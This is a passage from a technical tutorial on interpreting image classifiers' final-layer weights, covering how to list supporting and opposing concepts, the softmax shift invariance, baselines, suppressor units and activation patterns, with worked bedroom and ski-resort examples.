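Direct contributions can leave out important information. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) calculates them for a transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a kind of equation, into two classes. The arithmetic for each neuron was correct, but predictions based on the direct contributions of selected neurons were essentially no better than chance.

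*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes how to split the final class token among larger parts of the network as well, as a sum of terms from the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the MLP layers. Multiplying each term by the class weights gives that part's direct contribution to the class score. The split is simple for standard vision transformers, but it doesn't carry over directly to designs that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches.

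Attention can complicate the calculation in convolutional networks too. The ResNet versions of CLIP replace average pooling with attention pooling, which weights the positions differently for each image. A unit's effect then depends on where it is active and which attention heads transmit its activity. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) therefore calculates a separate contribution for each neuron-head pair.

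## List the concepts that support and oppose a class

Sorting the concepts in the bedroom table is enough to give an explanation in words. "Bed" and "lamp" support the class, and "stove" opposes it. This is harder in a real network, which has thousands of units, many of which share a label or have none. More fundamentally, whether a concept supports or opposes a class depends on which other classes and which level of activation we compare it with.

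### From contributions to two lists

For one image and one class, making the lists takes five steps:

1. Compute the contribution of every unit.
2. Add up the contributions of units that share a label.
3. Put labels with a positive total in the supporting list and labels with a negative total in the opposing list, largest first.
4. Cut both lists at a chosen length and add up the entries left out.
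5. Report the total for the unlabelled units and the constant on separate lines, so that everything still adds up to the class score.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example of such lists. They fitted a linear model that predicts a scene network's "bedroom" answer from the objects people had marked in each image, so its entries are concepts, not units. Of its 37 concepts, 14 support "bedroom" and 23 oppose it. The strongest supporters are bed (+4.2) and, oddly, sky (+1.3). The strongest opponents are coffee table (−1.5), sofa (−1.3) and drinking glass (−1.0). All three could plausibly appear in a bedroom but are more typical of a living room. The opposing list therefore seems to separate bedrooms mainly from other furnished rooms, rather than from scenes such as airfields.

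Grouping units by label can change the order of the lists. Mu and Andreas found ten units whose best single label was "bed". If ten such units each add 0.3 points to the class score and one "lamp" unit adds 0.8, grouping moves "bed" ahead of "lamp" to the top of the list, with 3.0 points. Setting all ten "bed" units to zero would lower the score by the same amount.

A group total can also hide a conflict between units. If one "bed" unit adds 2 points and another subtracts 1.5, the total of 0.5 looks like weak support. Perhaps one unit responds to double beds and the other to hospital beds, in which case the shared label is too coarse. A safer list shows the number of units in each group and gives the positive and negative parts separately. Grouping doesn't help with a concept that is spread over units with different labels.

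The entries left out of the list need a separate line that gives their total. *VLG-CBM* (2024) does this for concept bottleneck models, networks in which each unit before the classifier represents a concept chosen in advance. One of its bird explanations lists five contributions that add up to 2.85, followed by a "sum of other concepts" of 0.37. This remainder also needs to be split into its positive and negative parts.

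### Why a negative weight doesn't show opposition

We can make the stove unit's class weight for "bedroom" positive without changing any prediction, so its current value of −0.8 doesn't by itself show that stoves count against bedrooms.

Add the same number $\delta_k$ to the weight of unit $k$ for every class. The number can differ between units, but not between classes. The new score of class $c$ is

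$$s'_c = b_c + \sum_k (w_{c,k} + \delta_k)\,a_k = s_c + t, \quad\text{where}\quad t = \sum_k \delta_k\, a_k$$

The amount $t$ varies from image to image, but on any one image it is the same for all classes. Softmax therefore cancels it:

$$P'_c = \frac{e^{s_c + t}}{\sum_d e^{s_d + t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{s_c}}{e^t \sum_d e^{s_d}} = P_c$$

Suppose the bedroom network also has a "kitchen" class, with a constant of 0 and weights of −0.6 for bed, 0.1 for lamp, 1.5 for stove and 0.2 for the unlabelled unit. Adding 1 to the stove weight of every class raises it to 0.2 for "bedroom" and 2.5 for "kitchen". The stove unit now adds 0.1 points to "bedroom" instead of subtracting 0.4, so "stove" moves to the supporting list. But the network still gives every image the same probabilities.

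*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this numerically, applying the change together with a second one that also does not affect the softmax probabilities. Across 100 rewritten versions of a ten-class classifier, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

The same freedom affects heatmaps. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that subtracting a large enough constant from all the weights makes every weight negative, so regions that the heatmap used to highlight disappear. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that somebody could exploit this. Altering the network to shift all class scores equally left its outputs unchanged, but heatmaps based on the class scores were badly distorted and tended to look the same for every class. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

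The shift can also carry information about the image, because training does not constrain it, as *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes. In a classifier trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, making an image brighter or darker shifted the scores. A list based on raw contributions could then name "bright" as a reason for every class, although the shared part of its contribution has no effect on the decision.

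### Compare the class with something

The differences between class weights survive the shift, because $\delta_k$ cancels when we subtract one class from another. The gap between two class scores splits exactly:

$$s_c - s_d = (b_c - b_d) + \sum_k (w_{c,k} - w_{d,k})\,a_k$$

These gaps are also all that softmax needs. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by $e^{s_c}$ gives

$$P_c = \frac{1}{\sum_d e^{-(s_c - s_d)}}$$

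Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use this result to justify heatmaps of the difference between two classes. They prove that adding the same map, whatever it is, to the ordinary heatmap of every class changes neither the predictions nor the difference maps.

In the bedroom picture, the score is 2.95 for "bedroom" and −0.05 for "kitchen", a gap of 3.0. We can add a third class, "hotel room", to see how much the choice of rival class matters. It has a constant of 0 and weights of 1.2, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and its score is 2.9.

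| | Activation | Raw contribution to "bedroom" | "Bedroom" over "kitchen" | "Bedroom" over "hotel room" | "Bedroom" over the mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" unit | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "Lamp" unit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.03 |
| "Stove" unit | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.15 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Unlabelled unit | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Constant | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
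| Total | | 2.95 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1.02 |

The network prefers "bedroom" to "kitchen" mainly because of the bed, but the bed has no effect on the choice between "bedroom" and "hotel room". The lamp supports "bedroom" in one comparison and opposes it in the other. With these three classes, the probabilities are 50% for "bedroom", 48% for "hotel room" and 2% for "kitchen", so "hotel room" is the only close alternative. The unlabelled unit and the constant determine which of those two scores higher, which the raw list, headed by "bed", does not show.

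Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used class differences to test explanations of a network that classifies handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they ranked pixels by their importance for 8 minus their importance for 3 and erased the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the image. They then measured how much the difference between the two class scores had changed. The test has a clear right answer because it compares two classes.

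When there is no particular rival, we can subtract the mean over all classes, as in the last column of the table:

$$\tilde w_{c,k} = w_{c,k} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{d} w_{d,k}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends this because a unit with the same weight for every class has no effect on the probabilities and should therefore get a contribution of zero. After the subtraction, it does.

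The mean counts every class equally, however implausible the class is for the image. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. A "dog face" unit could have an above-average weight for all of them, so it would appear to support "Lakeland terrier" even if it didn't help separate that breed from other terriers. An alternative is to weight each class in the mean by its probability on the image. The adjusted weight is then the rate at which the logarithm of $P_c$ rises with the unit's activation, and the shift can't affect it. In the example, this lowers the "bed" weight from 0.6 to about 0.04, because "hotel room" now counts for almost half of the mean. For an image with one close rival class, the simple difference between the two classes' weights is easier to explain.

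### How training affects the signs

Many classifiers need little or none of this correction because their training penalizes large weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. The shift doesn't affect the predictions, so training can choose the $\delta_k$ that minimizes this sum, which gives each unit's weights a mean of zero. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) prove this in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, and also show that an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, makes the median zero.

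The stove weights show how much difference this makes:

| | "Bedroom" | "Kitchen" | "Hotel room" | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.14 | 2.8 |
| Mean of zero (L2) | −0.87 | 1.43 | −0.57 | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| Median of zero (L1) | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.09 | 2.3 |

All three rows give the same probabilities. In the last row, the "hotel room" weight is zero. This means only that it lies between the weights of the other two classes, and doesn't show that stoves are irrelevant to "hotel room".

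Even after training, a unit's weights may not average zero across classes. Each training image raises the correct class's weight for a unit by as much as it lowers the other classes' weights in total, so under ordinary gradient descent their sum stays at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Adding up each unit's weights over all classes shows whether this has happened. If the sums are close to zero, the raw signs already compare each class with the average class.

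The type of penalty may also explain why some explanations have long opposing lists and others have almost none. *VLG-CBM* reports negative contributions from a model with a dense classifier but not from two models with sparse ones. It suggests that a dense classifier gives negative weights to irrelevant concepts, while a sparse one keeps only relevant concepts. The shift offers a further explanation. Suppose a concept matters to just one of ten species. Weights of 1 for that species and 0 for the other nine give the same predictions as 0.9 and −0.1. An L1 penalty prefers the first version and an L2 penalty the second, which puts the concept on nine opposing lists. In that case, the extra opponents don't reflect any difference in what the two classifiers do. (Some negative weights have yet another cause, which is to cancel noise in other units.)

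Separate yes/no classifiers compute each class's probability, $1/(1+e^{-s_c})$, from that class's score alone, so adding $t$ to a score changes the probability. A negative weight therefore always means that more activity in the unit makes "yes" less likely. Setpal and Liu note that explanations of a single yes/no output are already comparisons, since the alternative is "no".

Oh and Noh use this by adding a second set of outputs to a trained network. They freeze the network and its softmax classifier, train a yes/no classifier for each class on the same features, and draw heatmaps from the new weights. To test the heatmaps, they kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how far confidence in the class fell, with a smaller drop being better. With ordinary class activation maps on bird photographs, the new weights reduced the average drop in ResNet-50 from 44% to 14%. But for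 VGG-16 on photographs of cars, they increased it from 31% to 44%. The sign of each new weight shows whether a unit supports or opposes a class in the yes/no classifier, but the softmax classifier still makes the decision, and it may use the units differently.

### Choose a baseline for the activation

Comparing classes determines what to subtract from the weight. The activation also needs a reference value to subtract. Multiplying weight by activation implicitly uses zero, which represents a completely inactive unit, but zero may be an unusual value for that unit. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

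A common choice is the unit's average activation, $\bar a_k$. The class score then splits into the score of an average image and each unit's deviation from it:

$$s_c = \Big(b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k\Big) + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,(a_k - \bar a_k)$$

The last section used this correction to remove units that are active almost everywhere, such as a "wall" unit. It can also reverse the sign of a unit's contribution. Suppose the stove unit's average activation is 0.6 and its activation in the bedroom picture is 0.5. Measured against zero, its contribution is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. Measured against the average, it is −0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = +0.08, so the unit supports "bedroom" because the signal for a stove is weaker than usual.

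With an average baseline, there are four cases:

| | Weight for "bedroom" | Activation | Average | Against zero | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong "bed" signal | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +2.4 | +2.16 |
| No "bed" signal | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Strong "stove" signal | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −1.12 |
| Weak "stove" signal | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.08 |

If activations can't be negative, a zero baseline lists only present concepts, which either support or oppose the class. The average baseline also lists missing concepts, which count against the class if their weight is positive and for it if their weight is negative.

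Both answers are correct. Setting the stove unit to zero would raise the "bedroom" score by 0.4, while setting it to its average would lower the score by 0.08. The average depends on the images used to compute it, so an explanation should state which images those are. For example, if the unit's average over bedrooms alone is 0.1, then 0.5 is high for a bedroom, and the contribution is −0.32. Shrikumar and colleagues say it may be best to compute contributions against several references.

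Multiplying the difference in weights by the deviation in activation combines the two comparisons. For "bedroom" over "kitchen", the stove unit contributes −2.3 × −0.1 = +0.23.

### "NOT" concepts

Models that standardise activations to a mean of zero automatically use the average as their baseline. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* and mark a concept with a negative activation as "NOT". *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) also splits each class score into contributions from standardised concept values, plus a constant for the class.

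Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, writes the average out explicitly. The model estimates the probability $p_j$ that each concept is present, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the concepts. The expected class score is then

$$b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\,\bar p_j + \sum_j w_{c,j}\,(p_j - \bar p_j)$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the concept's average probability over the training images. The first two terms give the score of an average image, and the last sum gives the list. A concept gets the mark "NOT" when it is less likely than average.

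In one example, a model trained with 112 labelled concepts and 200 bird species correctly identified a rose-breasted grosbeak with a probability of 83%. Its eight largest contributions were:

| Concept | Probability that it is present |
|---|---|
| NOT solid belly pattern | 0.00 |
| NOT solid breast pattern | 0.00 |
| Multi-coloured breast pattern | 1.00 |
| NOT all-purpose bill shape | 0.00 |
| White upper tail | 0.79 |
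| NOT bill about as long as the head | 0.00 |
| White under tail | 0.80 |
| NOT black bill | 0.20 |

Five of the eight are missing concepts, and Park concludes that the features a species lacks characterise it as much as those it has. The list is certainly more informative than one limited to features that are present, but the count of five depends on how the dataset describes birds. The dataset treats each breast pattern as a separate concept, so "NOT solid breast pattern" and "multi-coloured breast pattern" are two entries for largely the same observation. A concept is marked "NOT" when its probability is below average, even if it isn't certain to be absent. A black bill is marked "NOT" at a probability of 0.20 because the average is higher.

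The average baseline doesn't make the class weights unique, either. This model also ends in softmax, so adding the same constant to the "solid breast pattern" weight of all 200 species could turn that concept from support into opposition for a species without changing any prediction. A list of "NOT" concepts therefore also needs a comparison between classes.

### Absent concepts that the list can miss

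Some of the most important opposing concepts may never appear in an explanation of a correct prediction, because they are absent from the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Irish setter, a breed that resembles the Sussex spaniel. A network can recognise the setter partly because the picture contains no spaniel snout, but a method that credits only what is in the picture misses this evidence.

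To find opposing concepts, they compute contributions to the target class on pictures of other classes. For the bedroom network, this means scoring kitchen pictures for "bedroom". A stove unit with an activation of 2.0 contributes −1.6 to that score, an effect that would not show up in a typical bedroom picture. Averaging over pictures from many other classes gives a fuller list of the concepts that oppose the class.

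In the last layer, "spaniel snouts count against Irish setter" and "spaniel snouts count for Sussex spaniel" can describe the same probabilities, because the shift turns one into the other. Suppression is more definite inside the network. Hesse and colleagues say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a source of activity and a negative connection to a detector for the concept.

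For example, suppose a unit computes $\max(0, \text{fur} - \text{snout})$, where "fur" and "snout" are the outputs of earlier detectors for fur and spaniel snouts. On an image of a setter with a fur value of 2 and a snout value of 0, the unit's activation is 2. A snout value of 1.5 would reduce it to 0.5. Network Dissection would probably label the unit "fur" because its most active regions show fur. If the unit has a positive weight for "Irish setter", the explanation lists fur as support but leaves out the absence of a spaniel snout.

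A formula with "AND NOT" shows that a unit's active regions and a concept rarely overlap in the probe dataset, but not that the concept suppresses the unit. The activation after ReLU doesn't show this either, because it is zero both when nothing activates the unit and when something suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the images that make the value before ReLU as low as possible. Those images show what suppresses the unit, which can be listed next to the unit's ordinary label.

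## Know when a weight misleads

A concept can appear near the top of the opposing list even though it has nothing to do with the class. Comparing classes and choosing a sensible baseline don't prevent this, because the cause is a correlation between units. The classifier may use one unit to cancel noise in another, or it may divide weight somewhat arbitrarily between two similar units. In both cases, the obvious conclusion about the concept is wrong even though the weight is correct.

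### A unit that cancels noise

Suppose a network distinguishes ski resorts from other places, and only the amount of snow, $s$, matters. Its "snow" unit also responds to the picture's brightness, $d$, so its activation is $s + d$. A "brightness" unit has activation $d$. Assume for now that photographs of ski resorts are no brighter than others, so $s$ and $d$ are independent.

The best weights are 1 for "snow" and −1 for "brightness", because $(s + d) - d = s$. (These are differences between the two classes' weights, so the softmax shift can't change them.) Four photographs show the effect:

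| Photograph | $s$ | $d$ | "Snow" contribution | "Brightness" contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, dim | 2 | 1 | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| Snow, bright | 2 | 3 | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| No snow, dim | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| No snow, bright | 0 | 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The snow unit alone can't separate the dim picture with snow from the bright picture without snow, because its activation is 3 on both. The brightness unit alone is useless, but the two units together classify every picture correctly. Brightness is therefore a suppressor unit, which is unrelated to the class but improves the classification by cancelling noise in another unit.

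If the bright picture of snow becomes brighter by 1, both activations rise by 1 and the score for "ski resort" stays the same. But from the list of contributions, "snow +5, brightness −3", a reader would conclude that bright light counts against "ski resort". The weight of −1 correctly describes the effect of changing the brightness unit alone, which a change in the lighting never does. Using an average baseline only reduces the misleading entry from −3 to −1.

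*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for classifiers that predict a mental state from brain recordings. In one example, the class affects only the first of two measurement channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation to 0.92. Both weights are positive because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the channels cancels it. A suppressor unit can therefore also appear at the top of the supporting list.

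Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could act as suppressors in photographs. Unit labels can name these things too, so a suppressor may have a plausible label.

### From weights to activation patterns

To find out whether brightness has anything to do with the score, we can reverse the direction of the model. Instead of computing the score $y$ from the activations, we describe each activation as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

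$$a_k = p_k\, y + e_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $y$ are measured from their averages, and the remainder $e_k$ is uncorrelated with $y$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $y$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(a_k, y) = p_k\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Since $y$ is itself a weighted sum of activations, we can also write

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_k, y) = \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(a_k, a_j)\, w_j$$

In matrix form, with $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the units, this becomes

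$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The list of values $\mathbf{p}$ is the activation pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear classifier has exactly one such pattern for a given dataset.

In the ski example, the variance of the snow unit is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2$, and the variance of the brightness unit is $\sigma_d^2$, as is the covariance between the two. The calculation is then

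$$\Sigma\,\mathbf{w} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma_s^2$ gives a pattern of 1 for "snow" and 0 for "brightness". On average, when the score rises by one, the snow unit's activation rises by one and the brightness unit's activation doesn't change.

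If the units were all uncorrelated, each unit's pattern value would be the unit's weight times the unit's variance, divided by the variance of the score, so the weight and the pattern value would always have the same sign. They can have different signs only when units are correlated, and units that respond to the same photographs usually are.

Computing the pattern takes little compute for a network such as ResNet-50. One pass over a set of images is enough to calculate the covariance between each unit and the score directly, without building a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix.

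### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test weights and patterns on artificial data, where they know which features differ between the classes. Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements on an 8-by-8 grid of channels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger disturbance, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. They trained classifiers on the data and measured how well the weights and patterns correlated with the true map of the signal.

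| | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso (L1 penalty) | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge (L2 penalty) | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns, all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Penalising large weights helped, but all three classifiers still gave large weights to the upper right corner, which had no class signal. These weights were similar in all 100 datasets, so retraining would not have revealed the mistake.

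In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) used the same layout to compare many explanation methods. They created 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked class-related pixels above other pixels. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the activation pattern and related methods came close to a perfect score of 1. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, barely better than guessing.

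The cause is visible in the formulas that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive for a problem with two features. Only the first feature differs between the classes. The noise in the two features has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $r$. The best weights then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,r\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

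The suppressor's weight depends only on the noise, and it is larger than the other weight whenever $|r|\,\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual versions of SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features by considering different combinations of them) give the suppressor some importance, while the activation pattern gives it exactly zero.

Ablation also identifies a suppressor unit as important. In the ski example, without the brightness unit, the classifier gets at least one of the four photographs wrong whatever threshold is used. An ablation test would correctly show that the network depends on this unit, but it would not show that brightness is evidence against "ski resort".

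One reason to be cautious about how well patterns do in these tests is that the researchers define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class, which is very nearly what a pattern measures. If an important feature were instead one the classifier uses, the brightness unit would count as important and its pattern of zero would be an error. The tests are strong evidence that weights are a poor guide to what distinguishes the classes, but they don't show that weights are a poor guide to which features the classifier uses.

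Suppressors also don't always get large weights. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain, varying the signal's strength and the number of channels that carried it. Channels without a signal received misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked among the top ten. This is consistent with the earlier simulation, in which the disturbance made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%. But the researchers concede that it's hard to tell which situation a real dataset is in.

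### Networks that aren't linear

The pattern formula requires a score that is a weighted sum of the features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to other networks with a method called PatternLocal, which has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near the image to be explained, as LIME does.
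2. Give each training image a weight according to how close it is to that image.
3. Using these weights, compute the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of the output (plus a small constant for stability).

The first test of PatternLocal used an artificial problem in which the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. A third feature, the suppressor, contains only noise that also disturbs the other two. On 2,500 samples, LIME and two other methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

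They also prove that the suppressor's importance is zero, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it applies only if the neighbourhood around the image is wide. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the features look uncorrelated and equally variable, and the pattern becomes proportional to the weights again. A user must therefore choose between a neighbourhood small enough for the linear model to be accurate and one large enough to reveal the correlations.

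A larger test used 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing simple shapes on a noisy background. PatternLocal located the relevant pixels better than the other explanation methods on both non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, two edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters ignore the classifier, so this benchmark partly rewards finding the outline of a shape. The filters failed on examples from a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions, which had no clear edges.

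PatternLocal needs aligned training images, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that it may break down on ordinary photographs, where the same pixel can show different things from one image to the next. This should be less of a problem for pooled units, because unit 150 is the same detector in every photograph. If those units feed a linear classifier directly, the original formula is enough, so PatternLocal would mainly be useful for networks where they don't, such as VGG-16.

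### Are there suppressors in real final layers?

None of these tests involves labelled units in the last layer of a large image classifier. The closest evidence comes from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which studied the neurons of VGG-16. The paper compared two descriptions of the part of each neuron's input that determines its output, one using the neuron's weights and the other using a direction learned from the data in much the same way as a pattern. The learned direction captured more of the relevant information, which suggests that many of the weights of neurons in real image networks serve to cancel disturbances.

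That makes suppressors in the final layer likely, but we can't infer from it how common they are or how much they contribute. The earlier layers could remove most of the shared noise before the pooled activations reach the classifier. But the final layer is trained to separate the classes as well as possible, so it will use whatever correlations remain.

A direct test would be fairly simple. For each pair of classes that a network such as ResNet-50 often confuses, researchers could list the units that contribute most to the difference in scores and count how many have a pattern close to zero. They could then edit the corresponding concepts in the photographs to see whether the score changes. Until someone reports such numbers, it is unclear whether suppressors make up one in a hundred of the listed units or one in three.

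### Similar units that trade weight

Correlated units can mislead even when all of them are related to the class. Suppose a "bed" unit and a "pillow" unit always have the same activation. The score for "bedroom" then depends only on the sum of their weights, and the classifier can divide a total of 1.2 between them in any way:

| | "Bed" weight | "Pillow" weight | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
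|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one unit | 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Opposite signs | 2.0 | −0.8 | 4.64 | 2.8 |

All four versions give every image the same score, but their explanations differ. Suppose both units have an activation of 1 on a picture, and a "lamp" unit contributes 0.8. "Bed" heads the supporting list in the first version, and "lamp" heads it in the third. In the last version, "pillow" counts against "bedroom". Retraining can move a classifier from one version to another without changing its accuracy.

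Penalties on large weights limit this freedom. Ridge produces the even split, which has the smallest sum of squares. Lasso penalizes the first three versions equally, because their sums of absolute values are equal. With real units that are only nearly identical, the split depends on small chance differences in the training data, and lasso often keeps one unit and drops the other. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and its results fall between theirs. With no penalty, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays at its random starting value.

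The scale of the activations also affects the weights. If the pillow unit's activations are always twice the bed unit's, lasso gives "pillow" a weight of 0.6 and "bed" a weight of 0, because this produces the same scores with the smallest total weight. Ridge gives "pillow" 0.48 and "bed" 0.24, so the pillow unit contributes four times as much to the score as the bed unit, although both carry the same information.

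Weights can be unstable even when units are similar but not identical. In ordinary linear regression with two standardised features that have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each fitted weight across training samples is about 50 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The variance of the sum of the two weights is only about half what it would be. The combined contribution of such a pair is therefore much more trustworthy than either contribution alone.

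Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that a feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model, unless it is uncorrelated with all of them. So a concept's absence or low rank is weak evidence that it is irrelevant. For example, "pillow" may be missing from the list only because the correlated concept "bed" received weight that "pillow" would otherwise have had.

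The ranking misleads when someone treats it as a fact about bedrooms or expects another network to have the same one, even though the list isn't wrong for the network that produced it. To check the ranking, researchers can refit the linear classifier several times on random samples of the training images and report how much each contribution varies. They can also add up the contributions of highly correlated units, even if their labels differ.

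### Report the weight and the pattern

The criticism of weights came from brain imaging and only partly applies to image classifiers. A brain researcher fits a classifier to brain recordings, so its weights are part of the researcher's tool, not the brain. But the linear classifier at the end of ResNet-50 is part of the network, so its weight of −1 for "brightness" describes how the network computes its answer, and no pattern can replace it as a description of that computation.

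Patterns can also mislead in the opposite direction. If "bed" has a weight of 1.2 and "pillow" has a weight of 0, both units get the same positive pattern, because both are more active when the score is high. But setting the pillow unit to zero would not change the score. A list based on patterns alone would include every concept that tends to accompany the class, even those the network doesn't use.

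The pattern also depends on the images. Real photographs of snow are probably brighter than average, contrary to the assumption in the ski example. If the covariance between $s$ and $d$ is 0.5 and the variance of $s$ is 1, the pattern for "brightness" becomes 0.5 while the best weight remains −1. Brighter pictures then tend to have higher scores for "ski resort", even though the classifier subtracts brightness. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how much importance the suppressor should get in such mixed cases.

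Which number to use depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer who plans to remove or adjust a unit needs the weight, because it gives the exact effect on the score. Someone who wants to know which concepts accompany a high score for "ski resort" needs the pattern. An auditor worried about an unwanted cue needs both. Haufe and colleagues (2026) describe a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to judge applicants or removing its influence from other features, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

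An explanation should therefore give each unit's contribution along with its pattern, and state which images the pattern comes from. The combination suggests how to describe the unit:

| Weight | Pattern | Likely role of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Supports the class and accompanies it |
| Negative | Negative | Opposes the class and is less active when the score is high |
| Positive or negative | Near zero | Probably a suppressor that cancels noise in other units |
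| Near zero | Positive or negative | Varies with the score, but the classifier hardly uses it |
| Opposite signs | Opposite signs | Cancels noise or offsets a similar unit, so its label shouldn't be listed as a reason without further tests |

Penalties, correlations between sources and the choice of class labels can all affect the sign of a pattern value. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the method to brain recordings, reports only the size of each value. In an image classifier, the order of the two classes determines what a positive sign means, but penalties and correlations can still affect the sign. When the pattern value is small or changes sign from one set of images to another, "unclear" is a better description than "supporting" or "opposing".

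## Shorten the list without losing the decision

A full explanation of one ResNet-50 decision has 2,048 contributions, far more than anyone will read. Showing just the ten largest explains the decision only if the omitted units matter little, and in an ordinary network they often matter a lot.

### What the top ten units leave out

Wong and colleagues tested how much of a network's accuracy depends on the top of the list. For each class, they kept the ten class weights with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. Then they set those ten to zero and kept the others. They ran both tests on the ordinary ("dense") linear classifier and on a sparse classifier, in which most class weights are exactly zero.

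| Network | Dense: all weights | Dense: top 10 only | Dense: rest only | Sparse: all weights | Sparse: top 10 only | Sparse: rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
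| ResNet-50, ten kinds of place | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |

(The robust network was trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input.)

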